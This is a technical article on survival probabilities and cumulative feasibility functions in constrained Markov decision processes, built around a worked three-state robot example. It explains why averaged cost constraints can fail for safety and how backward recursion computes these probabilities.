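# Cumulative feasibility and survival functions in constrained Markov decision processes

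## States, policies, constraints and safe sets

A survival function gives the probability that a system starting in a given state will stay within a set of safe states for a given amount of time. A cumulative feasibility function gives the probability that the system completes a goal without first breaking a constraint. Both are used for planning under uncertainty, and they matter most when a single failure, such as a robot's fall or a burst pressure vessel, has lasting consequences. The survival function comes from stochastic control, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling systems under random disturbance. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) define the cumulative feasibility function in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, for planning problems that have goals and constraints but no rewards.

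Both functions build on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Its usual constrained version limits an average cost, which gives little information about any particular state.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a system that moves from state to state in separate steps, partly by chance and partly through the actions chosen by an agent (a person or program). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a list of five items, $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards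 count for less unless $\gamma = 1$. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. A randomised policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, in each state. If there is a deadline, the policy may also depend on the time left, since the best action with one step left may differ from the best with a hundred steps left.

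The value function of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from each starting state:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expected value, the average over all the random ways in which events could unfold under $\pi$. Nobody needs to list those ways one by one, because the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next. For a policy that names one action per state, this gives the Bellman equation:

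$$v^{\pi}(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, v^{\pi}(s').$$

For the best possible policy, the agent picks the action with the largest right-hand side:

$$v^{*}(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v^{*}(s') \Big].$$

In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) stress the idea behind Bellman's equation, which is that an optimal policy for the initial state is also optimal from every state the system can reach. A planner can therefore choose the best action in each state without considering the past. This property can fail under an averaged constraint, as a later example shows.

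### A robot with three states

Consider a robot that moves on a raised platform. At each step it is steady, at the edge, or fallen, and it chooses to move slow or fast. The only advantage of moving fast is that it covers more ground. The transition probabilities are as follows.

| State now | Action | Next: steady | Next: edge | Next: fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Slow | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
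| Steady | Fast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Edge | Slow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Edge | Fast | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fallen | Either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fallen state is absorbing, which means the robot never leaves it. A steady robot cannot fall in a single step because it has to pass through the edge first. With two actions in each of the other two states, there are four deterministic policies that do not depend on time: "always slow", "always fast", "fast when steady, slow at the edge", and the undesirable "slow when steady, fast at the edge".

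Lecture slides from UT Austin use a very similar teaching example, a robot car that is cool, warm or overheated and drives slow or fast. Fast driving earns double reward, and overheating carries a 10-point penalty. Such a penalty is the simplest way to bring safety into an MDP, but it allows safety to be traded for reward. If the penalty is too small, the best policy drives fast even though the car will overheat. Kushwaha and colleagues note more generally that a weighted sum of reward and cost requires tuning the weights and does not guarantee that the resulting policy respects any given limit.

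### Altman's constrained version

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Eitan Altman set out its theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Alongside the reward there is a cost $c(s,a)$, and the designer chooses a limit $d$. The agent then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

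where the first state $s_0$ comes from a starting distribution $\rho$. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Some authors use a fixed number of steps and no discounting. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, limits the expected plain sum of costs over an episode, meaning one run of the system from start to finish.

This problem is tractable when there are few states and actions. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the CMDP becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. An optimal policy may have to choose between actions at random. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with $M$ constraints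 some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy without randomness. With a single limit, the robot would randomise between slow and fast in at most one state, with probabilities that make its expected cost equal the limit.

The model's origins help explain why it limits an average. Routledge, the book's publisher, describes a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one of the book's worked examples is a single-server queue. Limiting an average makes sense there because if a network delays some packets today and fewer tomorrow, its operator cares about the total. A robot's fall from a platform is different because the robot cannot make up for it on the next run.

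### Averages over runs and over starting states

The constraint limits the expected cost, which is an average over all possible runs. If the limit is 1, a policy that costs exactly 1 on every run satisfies it, and so does a policy that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint gives no guarantee about the cost of each individual run. Its high-probability safety theorem also limits only the expected cost, and the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safety in expectation as insufficient for collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

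The problem gets worse if costs can be negative, because a very safe case can then offset an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They illustrate it with a language model that answers two prompts, where a cost above zero marks an unsafe answer. The first answer has a cost of −10 and the second has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. They also fine-tuned a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the averaged constraint did not make it safer, but training that penalised each unsafe answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

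Choosing the cost carefully removes part of the difficulty. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 at the moment it falls and 0 otherwise, its expected undiscounted cost is its probability of falling. But this probability is still averaged over starting states. Suppose the robot starts steady in 99 episodes out of 100 and at the edge in the other one. Starts at the edge then get only a hundredth of the weight, so the average can stay well below the limit even if the robot is likely to fall from there.

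In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) list two "fatal flaws" of the averaged constraint. Individual states can be unsafe as long as the average is acceptable, and the constraint does not identify which ones are. They note that the CMDP defines feasible policies, which are those that meet the limit, but does not define feasible states. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) repeat the objection in *Safe Score Matching* and say that most online methods still use the averaged constraint.

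The starting distribution also affects which policy is best. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every starting state. Tercan and Ozay (2025) emphasise in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a CMDP generally has no such policy, so the problem has to be solved again when the distribution changes. A designer could let the policy depend on the episode's starting state, but would then have to solve a separate problem for each one, which is impractical when there are many.

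### How an averaged limit distorts later decisions

The same averaging can affect decisions in the middle of a run. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example that Chong and colleagues later analyzed in detail. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time, in expectation, in certain bad states. From the start, it goes with probability one half into a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, which earns 10 per step, and action $b$, which earns 20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time.

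An agent that starts at $y$ should choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. An agent that reaches $y$ from the original start must not choose $b$, because the overall average would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit of 0.125. The two agents are in the same state and face the same future, but they have to act differently because of a branch that neither can now enter. Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by changing the constraint along the way, so that the limit falls from 0.125 at the start to 0.05 at $y$.

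The adjustment can also loosen the constraint, which is more worrying for safety. Chong and colleagues describe a person who wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. With a small probability $\varepsilon$ the person wins a lottery and must then decide whether to squander the money. After a loss, the sensible choice leaves 0.1 of the limit unused. Because winning is so unlikely, this slack loosens the constraint after a win by $0.1(1/\varepsilon - 1)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 9.9, which raises the winner's limit to 10.2. Since no share of time can exceed 1, the winner effectively has no limit, and the optimal policy is to squander the money. The same problem can arise when the robot, on rare occasions, stumbles to the edge of a platform, because the averaged constraint restrains the agent less in states that come up less often.

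Haviv's remedy was a sample-path constraint, which must hold on each run with probability one. This fixes the lottery example. But no policy can satisfy the constraint in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad time whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to what the agent can control. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how much control over safety the agent still has in each state.

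### Safe now, and able to stay safe

The safe set $K$ contains every state that satisfies the constraint at a given moment. Many authors express the constraint as $h(s) \le 0$ for some function $h$ of the state, so that $K = \{s : h(s) \le 0\}$. A violation occurs when the state leaves $K$. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning (2023)*, a survey, uses the term "state-wise constrained MDP" for the version with a hard limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues collect examples of such limits, including those on the torque of a robot arm and the pressure in a chemical plant, where exceeding the limit even once can do irreversible damage.

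A state in $K$ satisfies the constraints now, but a later violation may already be unavoidable. Ma and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, so at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres. At that speed, a car 30 metres from an obstacle is in the safe set but will crash whatever the driver does. A car 50 metres away is also in the safe set and can stop in time.

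*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction for deterministic systems. A state is feasible if some policy keeps $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every future step, and the feasible region is the set of all feasible states. Ma and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a state is feasible if some policy keeps the expected cost from that state below $d$. Their definition no longer averages over starting states, but it still averages over runs.

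For the robot, $K$ contains steady and edge, and a violation is a fall. Both actions carry some chance of a fall at the edge and some chance of reaching the edge when the robot is steady, so no policy can rule out a fall from either state. Applied strictly, the yes-or-no test of Yang and colleagues is not much use here, because both states fail it even though steady is safer. Randomness makes safety a matter of degree, and the natural measure is the survival probability, which depends on the state, the policy and the time remaining.

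Under every policy, the chance of a fall within the next two steps is at least some fixed positive amount from any state, so the robot will eventually fall if given unlimited steps. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon $N$, the number of steps over which safety is required. The robot is safe over the horizon if $s_t$ lies in $K$ for every $t$ from 0 to $N$. A single step outside $K$ counts as failure, even in systems where the state could later return. A robot that has to cross a room and one that has to patrol it all night may share the same transition table, but they need different horizons, and their best policies may differ.

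## Defining the probability of staying safe and of finishing safely

The robot on night patrol and the robot crossing a room also need different measures of success. The patrol succeeds if the robot has not fallen by morning, so the survival probability $V$ fits it. The cumulative feasibility function $\kappa$ fits the crossing, which succeeds if the robot reaches the far side before any fall. The chance of a fall an hour later hardly matters for the crossing.

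### Survival as a product, failure as a maximum

The usual definition of survival comes from *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008). The paper covers systems that mix continuous quantities with discrete modes. In its running example, a controller must keep several rooms within a temperature range but can heat only one room at a time. The definition also applies to purely discrete systems, such as a robot with three states.

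Let $\mathbf{1}_K(s)$ be the indicator of the safe set: it equals 1 if $s$ is in $K$ and 0 otherwise. Multiply the indicators along a run. The product is 1 if every state was in $K$, and a single step outside makes it 0. The expected value of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so the survival probability from state $s$ at time $k$ is

$$V_k^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\prod_{t=k}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_k = s\Big].$$

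The failure probability uses the opposite indicator, $\mathbf{1}_{\bar K}$, which equals 1 outside $K$. Its maximum over a run is 1 if the state was outside $K$ at least once:

$$W_k^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_{k \le t \le N} \mathbf{1}_{\bar K}(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_k = s\Big].$$

On every run the product and the maximum add up to 1, and therefore $W = 1 - V$.

$W$ uses a maximum, whereas an ordinary CMDP cost is a sum. When the robot is at the edge, moving slow, with two steps to go, it falls on the first step with probability 0.1. It stays at the edge and then falls on the second step with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so $W$ is 0.11. If each step that the robot spends fallen has a cost of 1, the total cost, unlike $W$, depends on how early the robot falls. A fall on the first step has a total cost of 2 and a fall on the second has a total cost of 1, so the expected cost is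 $0.1 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.21$.

The expected sum is at least $W$, so a limit on the sum also limits $W$, though more strictly than necessary. The one-off charge described earlier for a fall makes the two equal. To keep them equal in a system that can leave $K$ and come back, the designer would have to charge only for the first exit, so the state must record whether a violation has already happened.

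### Probabilistic safe sets

Survival probabilities turn into a set of acceptable starting states once the designer picks a level. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, Abate and colleagues define the probabilistic safe set of a policy $\pi$ at level $1-\varepsilon$ as

$$S^{\pi}(\varepsilon) = \{\, s : V_0^{\pi}(s) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The maximal probabilistic safe set asks the same of the best available policy:

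$$S^{*}(\varepsilon) = \{\, s : \sup_{\pi} V_0^{\pi}(s) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $\sup$ is the least upper bound, which is the maximum when there are finitely many actions. Every $S^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ lies inside $S^{*}(\varepsilon)$. If a state is in $S^{*}(\varepsilon)$ but not in $S^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$, a better policy would meet the tolerance from that state. If no policy can meet it because the state is outside $S^{*}(\varepsilon)$, the designer has to change the horizon, the tolerance or the machine.

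Over a horizon of two steps, the robot following "always slow" survives with probability 0.999 from steady and 0.89 from the edge. Following "always fast", it survives with probability 0.97 from steady and 0.64 from the edge. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the safe set of "always slow" contains only steady, and the safe set of "always fast" is empty. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the safe set of "always slow" contains both steady and the edge, and the safe set of "always fast" contains only steady.

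"Always slow" is also the safest policy for this robot from both starting states, at any horizon. In either state, moving slowly makes the robot more likely to be steady next and no more likely to fall than moving fast does, and a steady robot is always at least as safe as one at the edge. This policy's safe sets are therefore the maximal ones. More generally, when there are finitely many actions, some policy attains the highest survival probability from every state at once. A CMDP does not guarantee a single policy that is best from every state.

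*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) also defines the set of states from which every policy meets the required probability of staying safe. Steady belongs to this set at level 0.97 over two steps, because even the most reckless driving keeps the robot upright with at least that probability. The set is useful when the designer cannot choose the policy, for example because a person is driving.

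### From feasibility functions to κ

None of these sets reflects whether the robot completes a task. Functions that account for this come from separate research on planning for tasks with several subgoals. *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020) used the term "feasibility function" for an operator that summarises where a policy starts and where it ends up, so that a planner can jump from one subgoal to the next without simulating the steps between. In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) then built an agent on related operators, using goals instead of a reward signal. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, the cumulative feasibility function is a probability, with one value for each state.

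Control engineers had already been working with a similar quantity, the reach-avoid probability. Schmid and Lygeros define it as the probability that the state reaches a target set within the horizon after staying in the safe set until then. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses a version without a deadline. The function $\kappa$ is more general because the goal and the constraint can be random and can depend on the action.

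Ringstrom and Schrater define it in a task MDP, which has states, actions and transition probabilities as before but no reward and no discount factor. Two functions take their place:

- The goal function $f_g(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent satisfies the goal when it takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The constraint function $f_c(s,a)$ is the probability that it does not violate the constraint.

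The direction of $f_c$ is easy to get wrong. A high cost in a CMDP is bad, but a high $f_c$ is good: 1 means no danger, and 0 means a certain violation. Two products then describe how a step can turn out without a violation:

$$f_1 = f_g f_c, \qquad f_2 = (1 - f_g) f_c.$$

The achievement function $f_1$ is the probability that the agent reaches the goal at the current step without violating the constraint. The continuation function $f_2$ is the probability that neither event happens, so the task continues. The remaining probability, $1 - f_c$, is that of a violation, whether or not the agent also reaches the goal. For example, if $f_g = 0.3$ and $f_c = 0.9$, the agent succeeds at this step with probability 0.27, continues with probability 0.63 and violates the constraint with probability 0.1.

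### Reading the recursion

Suppose first that the path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is known, so that chance enters only through $f_g$ and $f_c$. The agent can finish at once, or continue once and then finish, or continue twice and then finish, and so on:

$$\kappa(s_0) = f_1(s_0) + f_2(s_0) f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_0) f_2(s_1) f_1(s_2) + \cdots$$

Every term after the first contains $f_2(s_0)$. With that factor taken out, what remains is the same sum started one state later, which gives the recursion

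$$\kappa(s_t) = f_1(s_t) + f_2(s_t)\, \kappa(s_{t+1}).$$

The probability of finishing safely from the current state is the probability of completing the goal now without a violation, plus the probability that the task continues with neither completion nor violation, multiplied by the probability of finishing safely from the next state. The two terms can be added because the agent cannot finish for the first time both now and later. Violations have no term because a run that breaks the constraint cannot finish safely.

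For example, if $f_c$ is 0.9 in three successive states and $f_g$ is 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, then $\kappa = 0.9$ in the last state. In the middle state, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 0.45, so $\kappa = 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. In the first state, the agent cannot finish, so $\kappa = 0.9 \times 0.855 \approx 0.77$.

When the next state is random, its $\kappa$ gives way to an average over the possible next states:

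$$\kappa^{\pi}(s) = f_1(s,\pi(s)) + f_2(s,\pi(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \kappa^{\pi}(s').$$

This has the form of the Bellman equation, with $f_1$ in place of the reward and $f_2$ in place of the discount factor. If an agent earned one point for safe completion and its run ended at completion or violation, its expected total reward would be $\kappa$. For a single goal, then, "reward-free" describes the meaning of the numbers more than the mathematics. That meaning is still useful, because $f_g$ and $f_c$ are probabilities of events and nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a fall.

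### Survival as a special case

The survival probability is a $\kappa$ whose goal is to reach time $N$. To prove this, we add the time $t$ to the state, so that each step leads from $(s,t)$ to $(s', t+1)$ with the original probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Let the constraint function be the indicator of the safe set, $f_c(s,t) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)$, and let the goal function be 1 when $t = N$ and 0 before.

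Before time $N$ the agent cannot complete the goal, so $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = \mathbf{1}_K(s)$. At time $N$ completion is certain unless there is a violation, so $f_1 = \mathbf{1}_K(s)$ and $f_2 = 0$. The recursion along a single path becomes

$$\kappa(s_N, N) = \mathbf{1}_K(s_N), \qquad \kappa(s_t, t) = \mathbf{1}_K(s_t)\, \kappa(s_{t+1}, t+1) \quad \text{for } t < N.$$

Substituting each line into the one before it, from the end back to time 0, leaves the product of all the indicators. The average over runs is then the definition of survival:

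$$\kappa^{\pi}(s, 0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big] = V_0^{\pi}(s).$$

Schmid and Lygeros express the same idea in words, treating a run as safe if it passes through a target set at a chosen time. Adding the clock to the state makes the model larger. With a horizon of 100 steps, the robot has 303 states instead of three.

When the task has a deadline, a reach-avoid probability can also be written as a survival probability. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) freezes the system as soon as it reaches the target or leaves the safe set, so a run that succeeds by time $N$ is still in the target at time $N$. Abate and colleagues allow the safe set to change over time. Combining these ideas, the reach-avoid probability is the survival probability of the frozen system when the safe set is $K$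 before time $N$ and only the target at time $N$. The same mathematics can therefore handle both problems, and the designer's main decision is what to count as success.

### The safest robot never finishes

That decision can reverse the ranking of policies. If the robot has a job that it can finish only by moving fast while steady, such as pushing a cart over a small ramp, then $f_g$ is 1 for fast movement in the steady state and 0 otherwise, while $f_c$ is 1 in the steady and edge states and 0 in the fallen state. The table compares the four policies, using a two-step horizon for the survival probabilities and no deadline for $\kappa$.

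| Policy | V from steady | V from edge | κ from steady | κ from edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow when steady, fast at the edge | 0.997 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast when steady, slow at the edge | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Always fast | 0.97 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.625 |

The "always slow" policy has the highest probability of staying safe, but it never finishes the task. To finish from the edge, the robot must first get back to steady. If it moves slow there, it gets back in one step with probability 0.8 and has to try again with probability 0.1, so the probability of getting back satisfies $\kappa = 0.8 + 0.1\kappa$, which gives $\kappa = 8/9 \approx 0.889$. If it moves fast, $\kappa = 0.5 + 0.2\kappa$, which gives $\kappa = 0.625$.

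Both policies that move fast in steady have a $\kappa$ of exactly 1 when they start there, even though one of them falls within two steps with probability 0.03. The first fast step completes the job, and $\kappa$ doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards. If the robot also has to return safely, the designer must include the return in the goal.

### Why 1 − κ is not the probability of a violation

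It is tempting to treat $1-\kappa$ as the risk of the task, in the way that $W$ is $1-V$. But an attempt can end in three ways: the agent finishes safely, it violates the constraint first, or it does neither. The three probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation before completion}) = 1 - \kappa - \Pr(\text{neither}) \le 1 - \kappa.$$

If the robot follows "always slow" from steady with a deadline of two steps, it finishes with probability 0, falls with probability 0.001 and has done neither with probability 0.999. Here $1-\kappa$ is 1, a thousand times the probability of a fall. Without a deadline, $1-\kappa$ equals the probability of a fall for this robot, because it eventually falls if it never finishes.

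In other systems the gap never closes. Suppose that slow movement kept a steady robot steady with certainty. "Always slow" would then never finish and never fall, so $1-\kappa$ would be 1 and the probability of a violation would be 0. The recursion would also become ambiguous, because it would reduce to $\kappa(\text{steady}) = \kappa(\text{steady})$, which any number satisfies. Ringstrom and Schrater point out that such spurious solutions exist, and they start their computation from zero everywhere to obtain the true value, which here is 0.

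Published definitions often combine leaving the safe set and not reaching the target into a single failure. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) assigns an infinite arrival time both to runs that leave the safe set before reaching the target and to runs that stay safe but never reach it. Ringstrom and Schrater end an attempt as soon as the agent enters a state from which the goal is impossible, and count it as a failure even if the agent has broken no constraint. A reader who treats their failure probability as a probability of harm will overestimate the harm.

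The inequality implies that if $\kappa$ is at least 0.95, the probability of a violation before completion is at most 0.05. But a low $\kappa$ may mean either that the task is dangerous or only that the robot is unlikely to finish it.

### Which requirement calls for which function

Survival suits requirements that last for a period but have no goal to reach, such as keeping rooms within a temperature range or patrolling until morning. For a task with a goal, $\kappa$ is the more natural choice because a policy cannot score well by doing nothing.

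Maximising $\kappa$, however, treats a violation and a failure to finish as equally bad. Suppose one policy finishes safely with probability 0.90 and violates the constraint with probability 0.10. A second policy finishes safely with probability 0.89, violates the constraint with probability 0.01, and otherwise gives up harmlessly. The first has the higher $\kappa$ but is ten times as likely to violate the constraint. For a delivery robot that might fall on someone, most people would choose the second.

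Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the criterion can also favour overly cautious policies, because any probability of a violation lowers $\kappa$. Their method uses time only to break ties on $\kappa$, so it favours a detour of a thousand steps that raises $\kappa$ from 0.998 to 0.999. A deadline limits such detours. Where a violation is much worse than an unfinished job, the designer can set two requirements, for example that $\kappa$ be at least 0.85 and that the probability of a violation before completion be at most 0.01.

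## Computing the function backward in time

A robot that survives 100 steps is either steady or at the edge after each of them, so there are $2^{100}$ different surviving runs, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to add up their probabilities one at a time. Working backward from the horizon, where the answer is obvious, to the present gives the same total exactly and takes only two new numbers per step for this robot.

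### The recursion for survival

At the final time $N$ nothing more can happen, so the survival probability is 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside it:

$$V_N^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s).$$

At an earlier time $k$, the product of indicators that defines survival begins with $\mathbf{1}_K(s_k)$. The present state is known, so this factor can come out of the expectation:

$$V_k^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_k = s\Big].$$

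Now split the expectation by the next state $s'$. If the policy looks only at the present state and the time, the Markov property makes everything before $s'$ irrelevant. The expected value of the remaining product is then the survival probability from $s'$ at time $k+1$, which gives

$$V_k^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_k(s))\, V_{k+1}^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $\pi_k(s)$ is the action that the policy takes in state $s$ at time $k$. Abate and colleagues prove the same formula for systems with continuous states, with an integral in place of the sum. If the safe set changes over time, the only difference is that each step uses the set for that time.

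The failure probability has a twin recursion. A state outside $K$ has already failed, and a state inside $K$ inherits the average failure probability of its successors:

$$W_N^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{1}_{\bar K}(s), \qquad W_k^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{1}_{\bar K}(s) + \mathbf{1}_K(s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_k(s))\, W_{k+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

The two recursions keep $W_k = 1 - V_k$ at every step, because the transition probabilities add up to 1 and the average of $1 - V_{k+1}$ is therefore 1 minus the average of $V_{k+1}$. The choice of recursion can still matter on a computer when failures are very rare, because of rounding. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so a failure probability of $10^{-17}$ comes out as 0 if the program computes it as 1 minus the survival probability, but the recursion for $W$ preserves it.

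### The robot over three steps and over a hundred

The table starts at the horizon, with no steps left, and each row is computed from the one above it. For "always slow", the value of steady is 0.99 times its previous value plus 0.01 times the previous value of the edge. The value of the edge is 0.8 times the previous value of steady plus 0.1 times its own previous value. The remaining 0.1 is the probability of a fall, which contributes nothing.

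| Steps left | Always slow: steady | Always slow: edge | Always fast: steady | Always fast: edge | Fast when steady, slow at the edge: steady | Fast when steady, slow at the edge: edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.937 | 0.613 | 0.980 | 0.881 |

The last entry for "always slow" at the edge, for example, is $0.8 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.89 \approx 0.888$.

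Starting from steady, the probabilities of surviving three steps are close, at 0.998 for "always slow" and 0.980 for the mixed policy, "fast when steady, slow at the edge". Over 100 steps, the same recursion gives about 0.897 for "always slow", 0.366 for the mixed policy, and 0.03 for "always fast". After the first few steps, each step multiplies the survival probability by a nearly constant factor, about 0.9989 for "always slow" and 0.9899 for the mixed policy. These factors differ by less than one percentage point, but the difference compounds over 100 steps. Starting from steady, the robot falls after an average of 910 steps under "always slow", 100 under the mixed policy, and 30 under "always fast".

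Over an infinite horizon, the survival probability is 0 under every policy, because the chance of a fall within the next two steps is always at least $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The most careful and most reckless policies therefore get the same score, even though the careful one keeps the robot upright thirty times as long.

### Choosing the safest action at each step

To find the safest policy, the calculation picks the best action in every state as it goes:

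$$V_k^{*}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\, \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k+1}^{*}(s'), \qquad V_N^{*}(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s).$$

The matching recursion for $W^*$ takes a minimum. Choosing actions one step at a time works because the weights $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are never negative, so a higher survival probability later cannot lower the survival probability now. In Haviv's example, a limit on average cost forced an agent to act differently depending on a branch it could no longer enter. That cannot happen here because surviving in one branch does not use up any allowance in another.

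With three steps left, a steady robot that moves slowly and then continues safely survives with probability 0.998, against 0.988 if it moves fast first. With one step left, it survives with certainty either way, because it cannot fall from steady in a single step. The safest policy is therefore not unique.

If there are finitely many actions, one of them attains the maximum, but a continuous range of actions may have no best member. Suppose a machine becomes safer as its speed approaches zero, but its motor cannot run at exactly zero. Whatever speed the designer picks, a slower one is safer. Abate and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a best action to exist: for every state in $K$, every time $k$ before the horizon and every number $\lambda$, the set of actions whose expected $V_{k+1}^{*}$ is at least $\lambda$ is compact. For actions described by a fixed number of real values, such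 as speeds or voltages, "compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its own boundary. The motor's set of sufficiently slow speeds is not compact because it lacks the boundary point zero. Failing to meet the condition matters little in practice, because for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some policy still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best survival probability from every state at once.

Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, prove that for any policy that uses the full history, there is one that uses only the present state and the time and has the same probability of reaching a given set. Taking the unsafe states as that set gives the same result for survival, so an agent gains no advantage from remembering its whole past. They also show that when the starting state is random, the best achievable probability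 is the average of the best probabilities from each starting state.

### The equation for κ and feasibility iteration

The best cumulative feasibility satisfies a similar equation:

$$\kappa^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[ f_1(s,a) + f_2(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \kappa^{*}(s') \Big].$$

There is no time index because the agent has no time limit. The computation therefore has no horizon to start from, and the unknown $\kappa^*$ now appears on both sides of the equation.

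For a fixed policy this is a set of linear equations, which for the robot we can solve by hand. Suppose that pushing the cart over the ramp now takes luck, so that each fast step from steady finishes the job with probability 0.2. Then $f_1 = 0.2$ and $f_2 = 0.8$ for that step. Under "fast when steady, slow at the edge",

$$\kappa(\text{steady}) = 0.2 + 0.8\,\big[0.9\,\kappa(\text{steady}) + 0.1\,\kappa(\text{edge})\big],$$
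$$\kappa(\text{edge}) = 0.8\,\kappa(\text{steady}) + 0.1\,\kappa(\text{edge}).$$

The lower equation gives $\kappa(\text{edge}) = \tfrac{8}{9}\kappa(\text{steady})$. Substituting this into the upper equation gives $\kappa(\text{steady}) = 45/47 \approx 0.957$ and $\kappa(\text{edge}) = 40/47 \approx 0.851$. "Always fast" does worse, with $20/23 \approx 0.870$ from steady and $25/46 \approx 0.543$ from the edge. The two policies that move slowly when steady still have a $\kappa$ of 0.

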